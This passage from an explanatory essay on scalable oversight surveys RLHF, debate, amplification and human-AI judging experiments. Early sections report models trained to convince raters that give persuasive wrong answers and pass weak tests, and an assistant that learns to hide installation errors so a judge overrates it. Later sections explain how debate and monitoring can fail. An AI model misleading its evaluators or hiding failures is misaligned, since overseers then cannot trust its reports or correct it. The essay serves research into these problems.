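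Here the ratings improved although the system did not, so anyone who relied on them would have reported progress. This differs from both outcomes in the earlier example of a rater who cannot tell answer A from answer B, where the rater's verdict stayed the same whatever the system did.

Wen and colleagues examined how RLHF had made the models more convincing. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong option often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible, sometimes with statistics. The models' programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to follow them and relied on tests. Many wrong programs then passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the rater's tests, although it passed 26.8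 percent of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3 percent.

The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. When the researchers instead trained models on the answer key, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding what convinces a judge, not from reinforcement learning in general.

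The study is weaker evidence about the limits of human understanding. The judges had three minutes, which was too short to read a whole passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words). That takes 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. They lacked time rather than concepts, and the experiment did not test whether an hour would have kept them from being misled. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters. A more capable model might be right more often, but it would also be more persuasive when wrong.

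Looking inside the network did not reliably reveal such answers either. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that detects almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code is doing so, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

AI judges have since proved vulnerable in a similar way. In their August 2026 survey of training with less human supervision, Yang and colleagues describe work by Zhou in which a system was trained to satisfy an AI judge that had no reference answer. The system's wrong answers became more convincing, but it did not become more accurate. The misleading answers also fooled judges from other model families, which suggests that a panel of different AI systems may share the weakness.

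The survey also describes SPELL, a system that answers questions and judges its own answers. When the judging part learned only from the majority of its own verdicts, errors built up until it marked every answer correct. The developers limited this by checking the judge against questions with known answers. This requires somebody to have answers for at least some questions, and it assumes that a judge kept accurate on those will stay accurate on the rest.

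### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even a careful judge with plenty of time can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see some of the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. It models a judge who values the right things and chooses between outputs consistently, but who sees only part of what the system did and has to guess the rest.

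In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and a judge reads the log. The assistant can install a package normally, which logs any errors, install it with a command that hides errors, or skip it. If the log shows nothing, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped the package or hid a failure.

In a hypothetical example, a working installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −8 because it causes trouble later, and a skipped package 0. Installation works half the time. A judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a hidden failure and a 75 percent chance that the package was skipped, and so values the log at −2.

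| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 4 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −2 |

RLHF trains the assistant to raise the value in the right-hand column, so it learns to hide errors. It would stop only if the judge thought more than 62.5 percent of empty logs came from hidden failures, because an empty log would then look worse than a visible error.

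Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF favors a worse system over the best one because it looks better to the judge, then the judge must, on average, overrate the worse system more than the best one or underrate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence. How good a system looks on average equals how good it is, plus the average amount by which the judge overrates it, minus the average amount by which the judge underrates it. A worse system can therefore look better than the best one only if the first amount is larger or the second is smaller.

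The paper uses the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where a system gets the judge to overrate it more, for example by hiding errors. It uses "overjustification" for cases where the system does worse work in order to be underrated less. It compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A suspicious judge is therefore not a complete solution, because the system is encouraged to waste effort on looking good.

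Like the theorem about proxies that leave out something people care about, the result concerns an incomplete reward. Here the reward is incomplete because the judge never sees hidden failures they would object to, not because anyone forgot to mention something.

A judge who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would not be fooled. If the assistant always hides errors, the judge would know that an empty log means failure. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect judges to know this much. They tried a more modest fix, in which the training accounts for what the judge believes on seeing each piece of evidence. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF failed, the modified version found the best behaviour three times, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

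The remaining failure came from a lack of information. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors, so the judge's choices cannot show whether the judge minds the difference. No method can infer a preference that never affects the judge's choices. The repair also requires the developers to know what the judge believes, although small mistakes about this do little harm when the judge's choices contain enough information. Lang and colleagues also mention the option of combining a few ratings based on everything the system did, which take more work to collect, with many that take less.

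### Rewards that come from outcomes

Silver and Sutton want to avoid prejudgement by using grounded rewards, such as a student's exam results for a language tutor, measured strength for a system that designs materials, and carbon dioxide levels for one that works on global warming. People can still act as judges by reporting consequences, which requires them to understand much less. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, and Silver and Sutton expect this feedback to produce better recipes than an expert's opinion of the recipe would.

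Grounded rewards have taken systems beyond their human examples in some fields. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, began with around 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then produced 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs, and became the first system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

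Yang and colleagues use a scale from L0 to L4 to grade how much training depends on people. They grade each part of a training process separately, so standard RLHF has an L0 part (the human comparisons) and an L1 part (the reward model).

| Level | Where the feedback or the tasks come from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer, preference or test for each task | A target for every task |
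| L1 | A reward model or AI judge that reuses human standards | The standards and the ratings behind them |
| L2 | The model's own confidence or agreement, a reference text, or an observed outcome | Most tasks and environments |
| L3 | As in L2, with tasks or environments that the system generates or selects | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions |
| L4 | Feedback, tasks and the system all adapt together | Intent, safety constraints and independent oversight |

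They describe L4 as an idealised case. The levels measure how much ongoing work people have to do, not how good or safe the result is.

Some automatic rewards rank low. Scoring mathematics answers against known solutions takes no human effort, but it counts as L0 because each new problem needs its own solution. Proof checking is L2 because one kernel can check proofs of any number of theorems, though someone or something still has to state each theorem correctly. Using a tool isn't enough to make a reward grounded. If a system runs programs while working on a problem but is rewarded for matching a stored answer, the reward comes from whoever supplied that answer.

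L2 also includes methods with no contact with the outside world. In one, a system answers the same question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. This is like the voting example, except that the voters are copies of one model and share most of their mistakes. Yang and colleagues report that such training can improve a system at first and then collapse, as the system learns to give consistent answers whether or not they are right.

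Rewards from tests, games and proof checkers are safer because the evidence comes from outside the system, but people still have to choose the right test. The survey finds that training tolerates some random errors in a test, but that accepting wrong answers generally does more harm than rejecting right ones. Rejecting right answers mostly slows learning, whereas the system can learn to produce a kind of wrong answer that the test accepts.

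Silver and Sutton's examples have this weakness. They suggest that a health assistant could turn the goal "improve my fitness" into a reward based on resting heart rate, sleep and steps taken. But beta blockers, a common heart medicine, lower resting heart rate without improving fitness. Their list of grounded signals also includes likes, which are people's opinions of the output.

Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the reward as they go along. A second network would choose and combine the signals that make up the reward, and the user's reported satisfaction would train it. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from outcomes. The reward would again depend on human judgement, as Silver and Sutton accept when they say that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. The judgement is easier because the user has experienced some of the consequences,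 but a user who feels fine after taking a medicine may still not notice its other effects. Waiting for consequences also takes time. Silver and Sutton point out that nobody can finish trials of a new drug overnight, and they think such delays might usefully limit how fast AI improves itself.

Learning from outcomes also has a different kind of limit, because a system can learn from success only if it sometimes succeeds. In one common method, the system tries a problem several times and learns from the attempts that scored above average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the system learns nothing from the problem. If it makes 16 attempts and each has a one in a thousand chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 1.6 percent. If each has a one in a million chance, that falls to 0.0016 percent.

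Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some studies that Yang and colleagues review find that grounded rewards make systems more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, but reduce the range of problems they can solve at all. Other studies find that longer training extends that range on some hard programming tasks but stalls on others. In both cases, the limit depends on which solutions the system can happen to find rather than on a judge's ability to appreciate them.

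A general capability ceiling is therefore unlikely. Judges' scattered errors cancel out, pretraining supplies abilities that judges only have to bring out, and training on outcomes can reward a strategy that no rater would have chosen. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, which is hard to reconcile with such a ceiling. A narrower version of Silver and Sutton's claim is still correct. If all the judges miss a distinction and nothing else in training reveals it, the system won't learn the distinction and may learn the judges' mistake instead.

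Premise 4 holds only if read broadly, since people still choose the tasks, write the tests and decide what counts as success. On that reading, the oversight gap is the more likely outcome wherever systems keep improving and people cannot independently test the results. How soon it opens in such subjects depends partly on whether skills learned from grounded rewards carry over to them. Yang and colleagues review mixed evidence on this. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked examples did, but reasoning learned from checkable problems helped much less with general questions. Even partial transfer would matter, because a system that learned to build careful arguments in mathematics could also use that skill in essays and policy advice, where its reward still depends on convincing the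 rater.

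## Splitting a hard judgement into ones people can make

A wrong but persuasive report can fool a rater who judges it as a whole, though that rater could easily check any one date or sum in it. Several methods of scalable oversight build on this by breaking a hard judgement into small ones, or by having two AI systems argue until their dispute narrows to a small point. Premise 3 (that people can judge only what they can understand or check) would then limit each small judgement, but not the verdict people reach by combining them.

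### Building up from easy questions

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. Suppose, for example, that a person can add two numbers but no more.

1. The person adds many pairs of numbers, and the developers train a model to imitate the answers.
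2. The person gets four numbers, splits them into two pairs, has the model add each pair, and adds the two results.
3. The developers train the model to give that final answer by itself.
4. The person uses the improved model to add eight numbers, and the cycle repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M. Each round of training teaches M to imitate Amp(M), and the improved M then makes Amp(M) better. After ten rounds, for example, the model can add 1,024 numbers, though the person has never added more than two at a time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described the end result as one model that imitates a tree of people working on small tasks.

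Errors build up in such a tree. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. If each goes wrong one time in a thousand, there is only a 36 percent chance that all are right.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced recursive reward modelling, which splits the work of judging an answer rather than the work of producing it. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), people train the first system with only their own feedback, and each trained system then helps them evaluate the next one. For example, people might first train one assistant to check whether a cited study supports a sentence, and another to recompute statistics. With their help, a person could rate long medical reports, and those ratings could be used to train a system to write such reports. That system might in turn help people judge a health policy.

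Both methods assume that people can split a hard task into parts they can handle in a reasonable time, and then combine the results. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this factored cognition. The person in the first example had to know that a long sum splits into shorter ones. It is much less obvious how to split the question of whether a country should adopt a new constitution.

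### Two debaters and 1,024 numbers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed leaving the splitting to AI systems. Two systems, which may be copies of the same model, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

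Suppose the debate is about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to read the list. Every number is 50, so the right answer is 51,200. One debater, Alice, claims the sum is 51,300. The other, Bob, disagrees.

Alice must now state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to 51,300. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, because the total is wrong. Bob picks a half whose stated sum is wrong, and Alice has to split it in the same way.

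| Halvings so far | Numbers in dispute | Alice's claimed sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 51,300 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,700 | 25,600 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,900 | 12,800 |
| 9 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 150 | 50 |

After ten halvings, Alice is claiming that one particular number is 150. The judge looks it up, sees 50, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023. A list of a million numbers would take 20 halvings, and a list of a billion would take 30.

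If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have found a wrong half and would have lost. So she does best to give the right sum at the start. Bob doesn't have to oppose her, since the rules allow both debaters to give the same answer.

Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the cost of the flights unless a debater thinks they would change the result. If Alice switches to Hawaii during the debate, she loses because she has given up her original answer.

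This works only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They say that only experiments can show where that is true.

"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment, with a program as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a different digit, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9 percent of the images. This fell to 74.4 percent when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. Alice's early commitment to exact sums helps in the same way, by preventing her from changing her story to fit whichever part Bob attacks.

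### Interactive proofs and PSPACE

A judge who can quickly check a proposed solution can handle the problems in NP, such as the guest-list puzzle. Irving and colleagues show that adding rebuttals, replies to rebuttals and so on lets debate settle every problem in PSPACE, provided the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it contains much more.

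One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, if the game has a limit on its length. Nobody could examine every line of play. But someone who knows only the rules can watch two perfect players finish the game from that position and count the score.

The theory builds on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, your friend can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, though he can't see the difference.

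*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why researchers added a second debater even though interactive proofs with a single prover can also settle everything in PSPACE. The classical single-prover proofs need an exact mathematical description of the computation they check. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so a protocol can only ask a person a question and use the answer. Unlike the general single-prover result, the debate result still holds when some of the steps are questions to a person.

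The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The evidence the debaters reveal must also be genuine, because a debate about an entry on the list is useless if nobody can look at the list. Even a polynomial amount of work could be far too much for a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the judge's effort by the smallest number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Irving and colleagues present the link to PSPACE as an analogy. It shows that a weak judge does not rule out strong supervision in principle, but it can't be used to predict how well people would judge real debates.

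### Judgements that do not come apart

Some judgements don't split as neatly as a sum. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand any three in a row but can't follow the whole. That is enough for Go, where the judge can check the moves one at a time, but it may not be enough for a legal argument whose meaning depends on how the beginning fits the end. The child at the chessboard had the same problem, understanding each move but not the combination.

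Chance creates another difficulty. Suppose Alice reports that 100 coin tosses all came up heads. Each toss could easily have been heads, so Bob can't win by pointing to a single false step, even though the whole sequence is extremely improbable. He could point to the total instead. But in a simulation of an epidemic, Alice could choose random events that each look normal and together produce the outcome she wants, and there may be no such simple sign that she has done so.

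People also know many things that they did not learn by reasoning in steps. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) distinguishes step-by-step reasoning from learning patterns in data. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles may be right to be 90 percent sure that one is harmless, but she might be unable to write an argument that would justify the same confidence to a patient who checked every step. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often in this position, and AI systems also learn mostly from data.

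### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the sum example, Bob could win because he could add up each half and see which was wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that debate can fail when Bob has no way to find the error, even if he knows that Alice is wrong.

Their simplest example is a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Quick tests prove that it has factors without revealing them. Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and splits her claim in two, saying that there are no factors below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but he can't always tell which. If he could, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor.

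Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob chooses a half at random each time the argument is split, he reaches the false step in one debate out of 1,024 on average. The judge would need about 2,360 such debates for a 90 percent chance of finding it, which is more work than reading the whole argument.

Bob could insist there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct. In both cases, one debater tells the judge the argument is sound, the other says it is flawed, and nearly every step the judge checks is true. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

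They admit that a judge could learn to distrust the argument about factors, because factors are well known to be hard to find. They worry more about their debates on physics problems, where they could build a misleading argument of this kind for every question they had been studying. The debater starts with a wrong answer and supports it with related claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. With ten such claims, if they are independent, the chance that all are true is one in 1,024. The argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but even the debater who built it doesn't know which claims are false.

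Honest arguments in these debates were also long and depended on many steps being right. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. In their view, many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

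### Estimating where the flaw might be

One response was not to split the argument at all. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can win even against a much more powerful liar. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which might mean documenting every line of a large program.

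Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to splitting in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but in their version Bob no longer has to find the false part.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of these claims is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
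4. She splits that claim in turn, and they continue until a person can judge the claim directly.

Alice earns a reward when Bob's probability is off in the direction she named, and the reward grows with his error. In the last round, his error is measured against the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is measured against the probabilities he gives for the smaller claims, so he loses if his estimates contradict one another.

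Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says each is 90 percent likely to be true. If Alice picks one at random and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so Bob avoids defeat just by being honest about his uncertainty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. They also prove that, for every dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low without needing vastly more computing power than she has, even if her argument is obfuscated.

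However, the proof shows only that such a Bob exists. Constructing him requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can do it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him. The bound on his computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims per split, with one factor rising from 512 for three claims to about a billion for ten.

### Stable and fragile arguments

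An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, suppose that each part changes from its correct answer with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for every ε. A low ρ means a sturdy argument. (An early version of the 2025 paper defined this condition wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error.)

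In the table, Alice supports a conclusion with 99 published papers or with a proof of 99 steps. The last column shows Bob's chance of catching her if she is lying and he checks one paper or step at random.

| Alice's argument | False parts needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance with one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and the majority decides | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and the majority decides | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
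| All 99 steps of the proof must be right | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) turned this observation into a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too fragile, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend that part in the same way. He doesn't need to know which parts are false.

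If Alice is lying, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of catching her at each level. Suppose that ρ is 4, every claim has 99 parts, and there are three levels. The full argument then has 970,299 parts at the bottom level, too many for anyone to check. But Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in a single debate, so 293 debates, each needing only one human judgement, give him at least a 99 percent chance.

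These guarantees hold for every question, while the prover-estimator guarantees hold on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better with the same kind of argument. So a cleverer protocol of this kind could not remove the trouble with fragile arguments.

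Both protocols reject fragile arguments even when they are correct. That is safer than accepting false ones, but it leaves the judge without an answer. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the fragile parts in Lean and argue only about the rest. Leike's example of a large program with subtle bugs is harder. One security hole can make a program unsafe, so the claim that it is safe looks more like the 99-step proof than the survey of papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would require the programmer to supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them. However, even many tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

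### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. Their method uses a single prover. It works when a conclusion would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements behind it changed. In one version, the number of judgements the verifier must request depends on the size of that share, not on the length of the work.

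Their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, shows how demanding the condition is. The verdict on the contract isn't robust, because a single bad clause could change it. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and going with the majority, which protects against careless answers. But if five people each judge 1,000 clauses, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still reverse the majority on one clause and so the verdict on the contract. Spot checks would probably miss those three changes.

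### Judges who make mistakes

Most of this theory treats the human verdict at the end of a debate as correct. It is also mostly about who would win, and little of it covers whether a system could learn the right answers from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues studied this learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). In their model, the debaters face one question after another, don't know in advance how the judge decides, and see only the verdicts.

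They prove that on some problems, opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating ones can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This doesn't mean that cooperation is safer, because their cooperating debaters both want the right answer, and the contest was meant to keep debaters honest when nobody can assume that.

Their result about mistaken judges is more worrying. In a standard model of learning from labelled examples, a system's error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong labels, but debate doesn't guarantee this. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that a system could learn after d mistakes if every verdict were right, but on which k wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. A judge who is wrong in 1 percent of debates could therefore leave the system wrong much more often than that, however long it trained. These are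 worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are among the questions people would want to ask.

### Questions that use concepts the judge lacks

A debate can sometimes get around a missing concept. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference:

- The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
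- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.
- So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

If both debaters accept the first three lines and Alice calls the last one a lie, a judge with some basic mathematics can see that she is wrong without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy. The judge has to trust that the debaters would have challenged any earlier line that was false, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

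This works because mathematicians have made the rules for using their terms explicit. Irving and colleagues point out that people constantly reason with complex concepts that nobody can formalise, and they consider these concepts hard to debate. Debaters could try to replace each unfamiliar concept with ones the judge knows, but Barnes and Christiano note that experts' concepts keep their arguments short. Without them, an argument may become so long that even the expert can't find an error in it, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. The expert may also trust a concept because of long experience with it, which is hard to put into an argument.

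Lechner and colleagues think that AI systems will surpass people mainly by knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned, because even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and probably succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. If they are right, a theory about breaking down long calculations covers only part of the problem.

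A debate can help a judge who lacks a concept used in the argument, provided the judge understands the question. A patient can understand the question "Will this drug shrink the tumour?" even if the best argument for the answer uses unfamiliar chemistry, and the debaters can aim for a prediction about the tumour that the patient could check. But if the question is whether a plan has some property that the judge cannot conceive of, the judge cannot tell whether the small claim at the end of the debate has anything to do with that property.

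A judge in the colour-blind friend's position could confirm that the debaters respond consistently to a real difference between two plans, but he could not learn from this whether he would care about the difference. Teaching might solve this problem if the concept were merely unfamiliar, but even a much longer debate would not solve it in a case of cognitive closure.

Irving and colleagues want debaters to admit when a question is too hard to settle, and would have the judge reward a debater who successfully argues that nobody can know the answer. They regard honest ignorance as acceptable but successful lies as potentially disastrous. People would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice if debaters did so too rarely, because noticing would require a judge who could tell which confident answers went beyond what the debate could establish.

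## How well people judge AI outputs, alone and with AI help

Debate works in theory if the debaters play well and the judge seldom errs. To find out how often real judges err, researchers give people AI outputs on tasks with known answers, offer some of them help, and count the correct verdicts. Because somebody must already know how to judge these tasks, the experiments can test people who lack time or knowledge but can't show how people would do when they lack a concept that nobody has.

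### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

In sandwiching experiments, researchers choose tasks on which specialists succeed but both the AI system and unaided non-specialists often fail. The non-specialists then try to do better with the AI's help, and researchers compare their answers with the specialists' to see whether they did.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, tested people on two sets of questions. MMLU covers factual knowledge, and QuALITY asks about stories too long to read in the five minutes participants had per question. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. This was encouraging because a plain chat is about the simplest form of help.

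Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. They averaged 4.5 conversation turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they didn't talk to the assistant at all.

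That strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the AI gets 60 percent right, both on those 40 and on the rest. The person answers the 40 correctly and copies the AI's answers to the other 60, of which 36 are correct, for a total of 76. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95 percent, the total rises to 97. The person then corrects two of the AI's five errors, both on questions they already knew the answers to, and accepts the other three without noticing. On a set of questions where the person knows none of the answers, they would correct none of the AI's errors.

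The transcripts are only weak evidence that people did this, since they may also have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't fit QuALITY, because participants could not have known what happened in a story they hadn't read. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and success, so part of the 2022 result still stands.

### Two debaters or one adviser

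Early tests of debate with human judges gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single exchange of arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts more than "consultancy" did, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested both methods with AI systems of different strengths. A longer version of the confirmation-bias paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), summarises what they found about consultancy. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. To see why, suppose that a judge accepts 80 percent of a weak consultant's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. The judge is then correct 70 percent of the time. If a stronger consultant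 raises these figures to 95 and 75 percent, the judge is correct only 60 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues reported the opposite for debate, as their title announces: *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. (An LLM is a large language model.)

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate, consultancy and direct answering across many more tasks, but their judges were weak AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. Debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that oversight succeeds less often as the difference in ability between the overseer and the system grows.

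A consultant assigned an answer to defend is a weak baseline for debate, because a judge who always believes the consultant is right only half the time. In practice, an AI system usually gives the answer it favours, which is often right. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested "open consultancy", in which the AI chooses which side to argue. Judges who defer to this kind of consultant do quite well, and Recchia and colleagues report that both they and Kenton's team found open consultancy hard to beat reliably.

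### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people who knew that an AI system was usually right could do better than by always accepting its answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could have done much better than guessing on their own. They could chat with a language model that answered 75 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly.

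The people who only chatted got 69 percent right, so they would have done better by copying the model's answers. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and got 73 percent, which was not clearly different from the model alone. But according to the 2025 version, reading both sides did make people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, which is the improvement an overseer needs.

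The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online. GPT-4 also guided half of the freelancers by suggesting questions to look into that could show whether its argument was sound.

The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Knowing that an adviser is usually right is a good reason to lean towards its answer before checking, but checking should then separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The rise in confidence may be due to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

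The experiment had a 90 percent chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also tested only one kind of guidance from one model. Recchia and colleagues want researchers to show that a scalable oversight method beats simple deference and keeps working as the questions get harder and the models get better, but they don't conclude that scalable oversight is hopeless.

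### Letting confidence decide who judges

A person and an AI system could also judge separately, and someone could then choose between their verdicts. This can work better than relying on either alone if they make different mistakes, which researchers call complementarity. In a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, described in the 2025 version of the confirmation-bias paper, human-AI teams typically did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than people. Where people were better, the teams usually did better than either alone.

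In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for cases where people still judged better than AI. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was factually accurate. Especially careful human raters provided the correct labels. An AI rater searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

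The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for majority votes among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, the AI scored 60.5 percent and the human majority 71.3 percent. Using the majority's verdicts for those sentences added about 30 correct judgments and raised the overall score to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

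They then gave people ten forms of AI help. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this kind of help on the 280 sentences, total accuracy reached 91.3 percent, which implies people judged about 85 percent of those sentences correctly.

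This is one of the best results for human judges of AI outputs, but as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made their judgments worse. The task also suited people unusually well, since anyone can compare a sentence with a quotation.

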